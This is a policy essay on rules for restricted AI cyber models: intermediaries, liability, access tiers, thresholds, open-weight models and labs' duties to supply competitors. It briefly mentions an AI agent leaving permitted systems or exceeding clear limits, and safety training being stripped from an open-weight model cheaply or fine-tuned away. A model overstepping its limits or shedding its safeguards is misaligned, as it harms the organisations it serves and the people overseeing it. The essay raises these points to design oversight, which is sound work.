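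| Client | Confirm which systems it controls, name someone who can stop the test and decide what to do about the flaws |

The security company could attach a reference number for the job to every request it makes for the hospital. OpenAI would not normally need the hospital's name, but it could see that 50 requests belonged to the same job. If one looked suspicious, OpenAI could ask for the written permission and suspend only that job. This would restore some of the visibility that the developer loses, without sending it every client's files.

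A hospital's logs may contain patients' names or details of unfixed flaws, so they should not be copied needlessly. If OpenAI, AWS and the security firm all kept complete copies, a thief could steal them from any of the three. The security firm could keep the full record, while the developer kept only the requests and answers it needs to detect misuse. The Commerce proposal would have required cloud providers to keep identity records for two years after a customer closed its account. Proof of permission might be kept for a similar period, but lists of unfixed flaws should probably be deleted sooner.

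The firm should tell the client immediately about anything that could interrupt care. It should also promptly tell the developer about stolen login details or an agent that leaves the permitted systems. A public authority needs to know about serious cases, because a developer may be reluctant to publicise its model's failures. One short initial notice could go to everyone who needs it, so that the firm doesn't have to write three separate reports during an emergency.

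The firm's final report should name the model and version it used, and the developer could provide a record that confirms them. The client also needs to know how the firm checked the findings, since the model can make mistakes.

**Liability.** Someone has to pay if an authorised test damages the hospital or a stranger's network. OpenAI's terms for trusted access make the customer cover certain third-party claims if someone uses the customer's login details in breach of those terms. They also remove the usual limits on the customer's liability. This gives firms a strong reason to protect their accounts, but a small company may be unable to bear the risk or find insurance. A law could cap liability for firms that follow the required steps, while leaving careless firms fully liable. It should also hold the developer partly responsible when the model itself exceeds clear limits.

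Some uses need fewer of these duties. A product that summarises alerts could operate under a standard contract with occasional audits, but a test that involves writing working exploits for a hospital's live systems needs permission for each job. If the law required the same paperwork for both, security companies might stop offering the safer product to small clients.

### Is the wider reach worth the cost?

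By September, OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. The United States alone has roughly 6,000 hospitals and tens of thousands of water systems. Approving each one individually would take a long time, and many would not know how to use the access. OpenAI says partners had built more than 35 products and services on its cyber models by September. One good product could reach hundreds of hospitals that already trust its supplier.

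That number does not show how many small organisations have benefited. The September announcement describes these services mainly as tools for "enterprise" defenders, and a rural hospital may be unable to afford any of them. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support, starting in the United States, and aims for defenders to use it within six months. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing body, told Cybersecurity Dive that such subsidies could help protection reach the "last mile". But a hospital will still need security after six months. OpenAI also does not explain whether the $1 billion values access at its normal prices or at what it costs to provide.

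Even with cheap access to the model, the whole service would still be expensive. Suppose a test uses 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, which would cost $440 at AWS's prices for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Two testers working for five days at $1,500 a day each would cost another $15,000, so free tokens would save the hospital about 3%. Money for testers, repairs and new equipment would help much more. In an open letter published in August, OpenAI asked governments to fund essential services that lack the staff or budget to act, as well as giving them AI through trusted security providers.

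Intermediaries can save time in an emergency. A hospital that already has a contract with an approved firm could get help the same day, without waiting for a developer to review its application. Firms that want to become partners face the delay instead, because they must apply, wait for OpenAI to decide whether their plans fit, and then build and test the service with OpenAI's engineers. A hospital whose usual security firm is not yet a partner must either wait or hire another firm.

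Distribution through authorised intermediaries could give the first approved firms a lasting advantage. Aspen Digital warns that when developers choose participants by unclear criteria, they influence which companies win customers. An excluded firm may never learn whether it was too risky, too small or unknown to the developer. Once a hospital has connected its systems to an approved firm's product, it may not return to its old supplier, even if that supplier is later approved.

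The partner page lists how 16 companies use the models, and many of them compete with one another, so OpenAI has not given the market to a single firm. But a local security firm could still be excluded even if these 16 large or well-known companies compete vigorously. Just Security expects many organisations to move to services protected by a limited number of trusted companies. This might make hospitals safer, but a serious failure at one of those companies would affect many hospitals at once.

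The duties in the table could make this concentration worse, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, insurance and record-keeping over thousands of clients. Regulators could reduce the burden on small firms by providing standard permission forms and a shared incident-reporting system. A sector body could also verify a hospital once and let any approved firm rely on the result. Small firms would still have to secure their accounts and prove their competence, but they wouldn't have to design the whole process themselves.

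A hospital that can't operate a restricted model has the strongest case for using an intermediary, because it needs someone to find the flaws in its systems, explain which ones matter and help fix them. The case is weaker for a company with its own security engineers, since an intermediary would add cost and give another organisation access to sensitive information. Such a company should be able to apply directly, as it can today. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that OpenAI's checks will not prevent all misuse. An intermediary's checks won't either, so the law should judge both routes by whether someone can trace a harmful request and stop it quickly.

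## Which rules should apply to second-tier models?

Most customers will never apply for a restricted model. They will use Fable, Sol, an older Opus model or something built on an open-weight model. Few proposals treat these second-tier models as a separate group, but several would determine how freely companies can sell them.

Some of these rules govern development (how a company trains, tests and protects a model), and others govern distribution (who gets the model and when). In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) described a system that licenses the two separately. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Only the last licence concerns distribution, and it might determine whether OpenAI may sell the model but not who may buy it.

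### Three tiers of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes different distribution rules for each tier of models. Tier 1 would contain deliberately limited models for education, which anyone could download and use anonymously. Tier 2 would serve researchers and businesses, with stricter identity checks and monitoring for more capable models. Tier 3 would contain models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, and their weights could not be public.

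National evaluation bodies would place models in tiers, using criteria from an international standards body. They would rate each model from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and the evidence of its safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

*tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)*

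A homework tutor that scores 3 for capability and 1 for everything else therefore belongs in Tier 3, even if its developer intends it only for schools.

Evaluators would rate autonomy by first placing a system on a scale from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only answers prompts, while one at level 4 can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. A system at level 3 works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world, which already pushes it towards Tier 3.

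Toh and Jain also express access as a number from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously). The maximum access allowed falls as a model's capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and rises with evidence of safety. They give no values for this maximum, so a regulator would still have to decide how much access to allow for each model.

The scheme would be much stricter than current practice if it were applied to the models on sale in December 2026. Fable 5.2 is at the frontier, so it would probably belong in Tier 3. Strong safeguards would qualify it for the broadest access allowed in Tier 3 but not for Tier 2, so Anthropic could no longer sell it to everyone who can pay. A coding agent built on a smaller model could also fall in Tier 3 because it works alone for hours.

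Toh and Jain accept that restricting access to frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they rely on a broad Tier 2 to limit that concentration. If Tier 2's upper limit were well below Fable, many businesses would lose tools they already use.

### A test before release

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, would let the public use a model like Fable if it passed an independent evaluation. Every developer would need such an evaluation before releasing a frontier model in the United States, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get the model before everyone else. An evaluator could therefore approve Fable, with its classifiers, for public use while reserving Mythos for defenders.

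The memo defines frontier models by training volume and capability but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether smaller models in the same family, such as Sol, would need the test.

Sexton suggests two evaluators. One is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which could easily use classified information but would be exposed to pressure from the White House. Its budget is only $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year. The other is private auditors licensed by the government, called independent verification organisations. They would be further from politics but would have a reason to be lenient, because the laboratories would pay them.

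The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, uses such auditors. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it is released to the public.

### Certification in return for legal protection

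Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who called the Fable shutdown "baffling", had earlier proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. If a customer misused a certified developer's model, the people harmed could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

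Companies might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known for approving careless developers.

Ball would regulate the company instead of each model, because developers now update models almost weekly. A certificate for OpenAI would therefore cover Astra, Sol, its older models and any models it uses only internally. The proposal is mainly about development and lets the company choose its customers. It could still affect distribution, because a developer that no longer fears lawsuits over misuse has less reason to restrict access to its models.

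### Companies that modify a model

A second-tier model may not stay second-tier after a customer modifies it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) or giving it tools. Most of these methods improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and it can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data are harmless.

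Williams and colleagues would put most of the responsibility on the original developer. Williams and colleagues suggest that it could have to test how customers might make the model more dangerous, monitor fine-tuning through its API, and vet anyone who wants to make large changes. Companies that modify models would at first receive only voluntary guidance. If harm continued, a regulator could impose duties on some of them, using three questions:

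1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Has the company knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards?
3. Does the company have another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer?

A company would have duties only if the answer was yes to the first question and to at least one of the others. It would then have to register with the regulator and show that its changes did not create an unacceptable risk or that it had controlled the risk.

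For example, a start-up that trains a regulated model to answer questions about hotel bookings would have no duties. A security firm that removes the model's refusal to write exploits would have to register, and might satisfy the regulator by running the model only in an isolated laboratory. A company that damages the safeguards without noticing would have no duties until it had reason to suspect a problem. If the model is accessed through an API, the original developer's monitoring could detect the damage sooner.

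Under the EU's AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, so the company that modifies it may take on a provider's duties. These include documenting the model and giving information to companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattacks. In 2025, Williams and colleagues wrote that the EU needed to clarify when a modification triggers these duties, although its AI Office expected very few companies to be affected.

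A company that builds a product on an unmodified model does not create a new model, but it may have other duties related to the product. The Act therefore requires the model's provider to cooperate with that company. For example, a company that sells recruitment software needs to know the limits of the model it uses.

The table compares the main proposals with the EU's existing law.

| | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What it governs |
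|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toh and Jain | Developers and users | The highest of four ratings | An independent evaluation body | Distribution, plus a ceiling on capability |
| Sexton | Developers releasing frontier models in the US | Training volume and capability | CAISI or private auditors | Mainly distribution, with some oversight of development |
| Ball | Developers that opt in | The company's choice | Private bodies licensed by a government commission | Development |
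| Williams and colleagues | Original developers, and possibly some companies that modify models | Changes that could increase risk | A regulator | Development and modification |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, including some that modify them | Providing such a model, with more duties for systemic risk | The European Commission | Mainly development and documentation, though the Commission can also restrict a model |

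### Fixed and relative thresholds

A rule that covers only dangerous or advanced models needs a threshold. A fixed threshold stays the same until someone changes the rule, while a relative one rises as the best model improves.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of dangerous abilities. A fixed rule restricts every model that scores above 50, while a relative rule restricts only models within 10 points of the best score. Both rules restrict the model when it has the best score. If a newer model then scores 80, the relative rule covers only models that score at least 70, so only the fixed rule still restricts the older model.

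The table adds a third option, an availability rule. It restricts a model that scores above 50 only if nobody can download an equally capable one. In the first two rows, the best open-weight model scores 40.

| Situation | Fixed rule | Relative rule | Availability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores 60 and is the best | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| The best model rises to 80 | Restricted | Free | Restricted |
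| An open-weight model also scores 60 | Restricted | Free | Free |
| A small firm hosts a new model that scores 55 | Restricted | Free | Free |

A rise in the best score doesn't make the older model any less dangerous, but the relative rule lifts its restrictions anyway. That makes sense only if defenders have used the time to prepare. The rule can also restrict a model for too long. If the best score stayed at 60 for two years, the older model would remain restricted even after defenders had fixed the flaws it could find.

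The fixed rule has the opposite problem, because it covers more and more models as the technology spreads, including those of small firms. Ball objects to fixed thresholds for this reason, but he thinks moving thresholds also work poorly when models change every week.

An open-weight model that scores 60 makes the fixed rule much less useful. The rule could stop a company from publishing such a model where the law applies. But once a foreign company has published one, restricting a hosted model with the same score denies attackers very little and still keeps out honest customers.

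The relative rule would allow the open-weight release, because 60 is well below 80. That is its most serious flaw, since nobody can undo the release if it turns out to be dangerous.

The availability rule would forbid publishing the first open-weight model to score 60. It would lift restrictions on comparable hosted models only if someone published such an open-weight model anyway. A reckless release abroad would then loosen the rules at home, but keeping them tight would not stop attackers from using the released model. For hacking, where open-weight models lag by only a few months, this rule fits the evidence better than the other two. The best model, which scores 80, would stay restricted under all three rules.

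A relative rule must also specify which models can count as the best. If unreleased models count, a company can lift the restrictions on its older model by announcing a better one that nobody outside the company has used. If only models on sale count, withholding the better model also keeps the older one restricted for longer.

The fixed thresholds that governments have adopted mostly measure training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which is in force, and a US reporting threshold of 10^26, which the government has revoked. Neither threshold includes the computing power a model uses when it answers. A model trained with 10^24 operations might match the single-attempt performance of one trained with 10^26 if it tries a problem many times or reasons for longer. A small second-tier model could therefore fall below a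 training threshold and still be dangerous. A test of what the model can do, such as the classified hacking benchmark in the June order, avoids this problem if the evaluators give the model enough time and tools.

### When should a restriction end?

A restriction could end on a date set in advance, when there is evidence that defences are ready, or when a regulator decides to lift it. Each option puts the burden of proof on a different party.

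| What ends the restriction | Who has to prove something | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The regulator, if it wants an extension | Defences may not be ready |
| Evidence that defences are ready | The developer or another supporter of release | The restriction may never end |
| A regulator's decision | The developer, if silence means no; the regulator, if silence means yes | Delay and political pressure |

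Open-source software shows why it would be risky to wait for every defence. The backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported roughly tripled between May and November 2026. If the law had required maintainers to clear that backlog before access to Mythos could be widened, the expected delay would have grown each month. Such a test would also make the release depend on volunteers, whom Anthropic cannot make work faster.

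A fairer test would be whether the developer's safeguards withstand attack and whether the most important defenders have had a reasonable chance to make repairs.

Sexton wants any decision to block or release a model to have a time limit and, where possible, to be reversible. The developer would have to satisfy the evaluator before release, but the government would presumably have to make its case again to keep blocking the model after the decision expired. A second-tier model would then not stay restricted merely because officials had forgotten about it.

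MAIAM sets no expiry date. A model may be placed one tier higher until its developer supplies evidence that it is safe. Under Ball's plan, a developer needs no permission to release a model but has to satisfy a certifier to get legal protection. Someone harmed by misuse would then have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Under Williams and colleagues' test, companies that modify models would have to show that the risk is acceptable.

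Automatic expiry is the best default for restrictions on a hosted second-tier model. A restriction might last 90 days, and officials could extend it only by publishing evidence that the danger continues. If they let it lapse too soon, they could impose it again, because the model would still be on the developer's computers. The developer could keep its own filters after the restriction expired.

A developer can't recall open weights once they are published, so it should have to pass a test before releasing weights that could be dangerous, even if the test takes longer than planned.

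### Can these rules bind open-weight models?

A government can require a company under its authority to test a model before publishing the weights, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards. Williams and colleagues warn that many of the duties they suggest for original developers, which include monitoring and vetting customers, would be impractical for open models.

Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards on also proves little, because users can remove them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs. A sensible test would therefore include a version of the open-weight model without safeguards. A hosted model could then pass because its filters work, while an equally capable open-weight model failed. The difference in results would reflect a real risk, but it would also favour companies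 that sell closed models.

The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 made this conflict public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Critics including David Sacks replied that tighter scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public mainly protect the largest companies from competitors.

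On 22 July, a letter on behalf of 179 start-ups argued that they needed cheap foreign models to survive. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led a separate open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. According to the blog post *Cui Bono*, the number of companies that had signed the second letter grew from 25 to more than 270 within two weeks.

OpenAI and Google signed the coalition's letter days after it appeared, but Anthropic did not. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei denied wanting a ban on open models. He wanted mandatory safety tests for open and closed models, tighter chip controls, and action against distillation. But Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

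Anthropic clearly stood to gain. *Cui Bono* points out that chip controls and action against distillation would protect the money spent on training closed models. The other side had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and the start-ups wanted lower prices. We can't judge from these interests whether open-weight models are dangerous. The better evidence comes from the British government's tests, in which the safeguards on two Chinese open-weight models barely hindered hacking tasks.

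Self-interest is a greater concern when companies help to design the tests. In September, Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quoted a post in which Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending they needed evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". Sacks's objection is strong when weak models would be tested merely because they compete with stronger ones, but it is less convincing for an open-weight model that trails the frontier and can still build working exploits.

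A government could reduce the suspicion by choosing evaluators with no financial ties to the laboratories and by testing closed models as hard as open ones, including with jailbreaks.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. An American law could stop cloud companies in the United States from hosting an untested Chinese model, or require them to monitor its use. Ansari notes that these controls can remain in place after someone has fine-tuned away the model's own protections. But they would not affect an attacker who runs the model on their own computers. Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish frontier weights regardless, and expect their scheme to make this rarer and more expensive without ending it.

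### What would compliance cost a small firm?

Suppose that testing a model and preparing the paperwork costs $500,000. At its average rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in that much revenue in about four minutes. A start-up with $2 million in annual revenue would have to spend 25% of that. Some start-ups would leave the market, and others might ignore the rules.

The number of employees, one of the criteria that Williams and colleagues consider, is a poor guide to how dangerous a firm's work is, because fine-tuning costs so little. A firm of five people could remove the safeguards from a capable model, and a company of 5,000 might only train one to sort invoices. Exempting small firms would be the simplest remedy, but it could also encourage large ones to do risky work through small subsidiaries.

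A better rule would let firms reuse the original developer's safety work. The developer could publish a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough for certain uses) and list the changes it covers. A start-up that stayed within those limits would only have to record its changes. Aviation regulators similarly apply little oversight to minor changes to aircraft and require new certification for major ones.

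This depends on the developer setting useful limits. If the law made the developer responsible for everything customers did to its model, the developer might ban fine-tuning, and small firms would be unable to adapt the model.

A start-up that stayed out of Ball's voluntary system would face no direct cost, but it would have less protection from lawsuits than certified competitors, and large customers might insist on a certificate. Ball suggests that some private bodies could specialise in start-ups, which might make certification cheaper.

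The choice of threshold may matter more to small firms than any exemption. In the earlier example, a small firm hosts a model that scores 55 when anyone can already download one that scores 60. The fixed rule would make the firm pay for testing and turn away customers, even though attackers could use the better model instead. The availability rule would require neither.

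## Should laboratories be obliged to supply their competitors?

A company that builds a coding assistant on Claude buys its most important component from Anthropic, which also sells a coding assistant, Claude Code. OpenAI likewise supplies companies that compete with its coding agent, Codex. Either laboratory could damage a competitor by cutting off its access, raising its price or supplying it with an older model. Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers unless it dominates a market, and no laboratory clearly does.

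### Windsurf and Claude

In early June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay, according to its announcement, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf stopped offering those models to free users unless they supplied their own API key, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini as an alternative.

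Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed this was the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power and a preference for lasting partnerships. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that Windsurf was still independent, as far as the public knew.

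OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company in July. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude again, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, so Anthropic seems to have objected to OpenAI as the owner, not to competition in general.

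### Cursor and OpenAI

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Claude Code, Codex and others. The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but refused to supply future models, including GPT-6 Astra.

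Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys.

On 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that adds Astra and keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

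### When is it illegal to refuse to sell?

In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits a company from unlawfully gaining or keeping a monopoly. A company without monopoly power, or a realistic prospect of getting it, can normally refuse to supply any customer, provided it decides alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to boycott Cursor, a much stricter rule would apply.

Even a monopolist is usually free to refuse to supply its competitors. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that controlled three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that competitor its lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had ended a profitable arrangement without a convincing business reason. In *Trinko* (2004), a case about Verizon's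 telephone network, the court placed *Aspen Skiing* near the limit of what the law prohibits.

Competitors sometimes rely instead on the essential-facilities doctrine, under which the owner of something that others cannot do without may have to share it. A federal appeals court set out four requirements in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983):

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
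3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected this doctrine, so a company that relies on it takes a considerable risk.

EU law is somewhat more favourable to the excluded company. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which can exist at a lower market share than a monopoly under US law. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal is unlawful only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to that company's business. The delivery network was not indispensable because the newspaper could use the post, shops and kiosks instead.

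The court relaxed this test in 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an app for electric-car charging. The court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company has developed a platform for other companies to use. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

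### Applying the tests to a coding product

A laboratory might put its best model in its own coding product and offer competing products only a second-tier model. The law may treat this conduct differently depending on whether the laboratory has ever sold the best model to outsiders. The table assumes the laboratory already has a monopoly or a dominant position. Without one, a claim against it fails in every row.

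| Test | Best model never sold to outsiders | Best model sold, then withdrawn from competitors |
|---|---|---|
| *Aspen Skiing* | Claim very likely fails, because no earlier arrangement exists | Claim possible if the laboratory gave up profitable sales in order to weaken competitors |
| Essential facilities | Claim fails if competitors can use another model | Same |
| *Bronner* | Competitor must show that the model is indispensable | May not apply |
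| Android Auto | Probably does not apply | May apply, because the laboratory built its API for others |

No court has yet decided whether a model's API counts as a platform in the Android Auto sense. A laboratory could also argue that each new model is a separate product, so selling earlier models does not oblige it to sell new ones.

If the distinction holds, it gives laboratories an unfortunate incentive to withhold their best models, because opening a model to everyone increases the risk of a legal duty to keep supplying it. A stricter duty to supply could therefore lead some laboratories to keep more models to themselves.

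An excluded company's claim is weaker when several models are nearly equal, because it is harder to show that any laboratory is dominant and the company can use another model. Among the flagship models on sale in November 2026, the lead changed within days. If the withheld model completed 90% of programming tasks and a competing model on open sale completed 85%, a court would be unlikely to call the withheld model indispensable. The claim would be much stronger if the next best model completed only 40%.

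Cursor would have found it very hard to meet the *Bronner* test. It could offer its users models from Anthropic and Google, and it had based its own coding model, Composer 2, on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Chinese models like Kimi may not remain an alternative, because Cursor has told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing them out, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

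If every laboratory independently kept its best model for its own products, none would have a monopoly, so an excluded start-up would have little recourse under American law unless it could prove an agreement between the laboratories. EU law recognises collective dominance, but it is difficult to prove.

Competition cases are also slow, so even a company that was certain to win in court might lose its customers before the judgment. The European Commission opened its investigation into Google's treatment of competing shopping services in 2010, and the final judgment came in 2024. By comparison, Windsurf lost its supply of Claude for about six weeks.

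### The case for neutrality rules

Asad Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, want rules that would apply without such a case. Their Brookings Institution commentary, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), compares leading AI models to railways and telephone networks, which governments have required to serve customers without discrimination.

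Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that start-ups depend on three suppliers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a large American start-up programme, were built around AI, and nearly all of these relied on the three. Customers paid over $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Ramzanali and Wheeler object to a laboratory using its control of a model to hold back other companies' applications, but not to it making its own.

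Their rules would prohibit a laboratory from:

- discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service;
- cutting off a customer because it competes with the laboratory elsewhere;
- slowing down competitors while giving its own applications priority;
- using customers' data to build copies of their products.

The second rule would have covered Windsurf if it also protected a company that a competitor was about to buy, since Kaplan gave OpenAI's interest in buying Windsurf as the main reason for the refusal. Cursor's case is less clear, because OpenAI gave past breaches of contract as its reason, and a regulator would have to decide whether that refusal was "unjust".

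The rules also leave open whether a laboratory may keep its best model for itself. A narrow rule would require equal treatment only among outside customers, so a laboratory that sold the model to none of them would comply. A broader rule would require the laboratory to treat competitors no worse than its own coding product. Only the broader rule would constrain the laboratory in the table's first column, and it would interfere much more with how a company designs its products.

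The comparison with railways also has limits. A town often had one railway, and building a second was impractical, whereas a coding tool can offer models from several laboratories at once, as Cursor did. But customers may leave if the tool loses a model they strongly prefer, and switching an application to another supplier takes time.

#### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that control important digital services such as search engines and app stores. Ramzanali and Wheeler point out that the Act already prohibits self-preferencing, tying products together and discriminatory access to platforms. They think these prohibitions suit AI well in principle, but note that the Commission decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

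The Commission announced that decision on 28 April 2026, in its first review of the Act. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that the Commission considered it too early to amend the Act. The Act can still apply to AI inside a service it already covers, or to AI that fits an existing category such as virtual assistants. Gemini's answers inside Google Search could fall under the Act, while Anthropic's sale of Claude to a coding company probably does not.

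Adding generative AI to the list requires new legislation, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve. That rarely happens within a few months, so generative AI was almost certainly still not on the list in December 2026. The next compulsory review is due in 2029, though the Commission can act sooner.

Even with generative AI on the list, the Act might help a coding company less than Ramzanali and Wheeler suggest. The Act's duty to offer business users fair and non-discriminatory access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. Its main ban on self-preferencing concerns rankings, such as the order of search results. The Act would probably need new wording to create a duty to supply models.

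Cloud services offer another possible route, because the Act already lists them. Pinsent Masons describes investigations the Commission opened in late 2025 into whether to bring certain Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under the Act. Both companies resell laboratories' models, so new duties could affect how they treat start-ups that buy through them, but wouldn't necessarily make OpenAI or Anthropic supply a model to Amazon or Microsoft.

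ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, objects that special regimes like the DMA become outdated faster than general competition law, whose open-ended standards can adapt. This is a real risk for AI, since the DMA's list of covered services, written in 2022, left out chatbots. But general competition law adapts slowly, through cases that can last longer than several generations of models.

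### Investment, prices and computing power

A laboratory that must share every advance with its competitors has less reason to invest in new ones. The Supreme Court made this argument in *Trinko* and added that competitors have less reason to build their own facilities if they can always use somebody else's. For example, a start-up with guaranteed access to Claude might never train a competing model.

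However, a laboratory obliged to sell to its competitors would still earn money from the model if it could charge its normal price. It would lose only the extra profit it could have made by excluding them, which may be large if the model is much better than any other. The objection is therefore strongest when a laboratory has made an expensive breakthrough, which is also when customers would most want access.

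The duty also needs some control over price, or the laboratory could comply by setting a price no competitor could afford. Requiring it to charge every customer the same may not be enough. Suppose a laboratory charges $40 per million output tokens and sells its own coding product for $200 a month. If a typical subscriber uses 10 million output tokens a month, a competitor would pay $400 for the tokens alone and could not match the subscription price without losing money. A regulator could test whether the laboratory's product would still make a profit if the laboratory paid the same price for tokens as its competitors. This would require access to the laboratory's accounts.

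When a laboratory is short of computing power, as Kaplan said Anthropic was in 2025, a neutrality rule could require it to cut its own product's share by the same proportion as its customers'. Suppose the laboratory's product uses 40 units of capacity, a competing product uses 20 and other customers use 40. If capacity fell from 100 units to 80, equal cuts of 20% would leave them with 32, 16 and 32 units. If the laboratory protected its own product instead, the competitor and other customers would have 40 units between them rather than 48.

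Cutting every customer's capacity by the same percentage is simple, but it favours those who used the most before the shortage and leaves nothing for new customers. It also ignores need, although a hospital's security system may matter more than a coding assistant. A regulator could let the laboratory allocate capacity differently if the laboratory published its priorities in advance and did not favour its own product merely because of who owned it.

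### Is safety the reason or the pretext?

A laboratory should be able to refuse a customer that leaks login details, resells access to strangers, removes safeguards or uses the model's answers to train a competing one. A duty to supply without exceptions for these cases would force the laboratory to help a dishonest competitor copy its model.

A laboratory can also easily use safety as an excuse, because it holds most of the evidence and can say that publishing it would help attackers. Anthropic did not claim a safety reason in the Windsurf case. OpenAI's reason for dropping Cursor combined safety with trust, and the facts fit more than one explanation.

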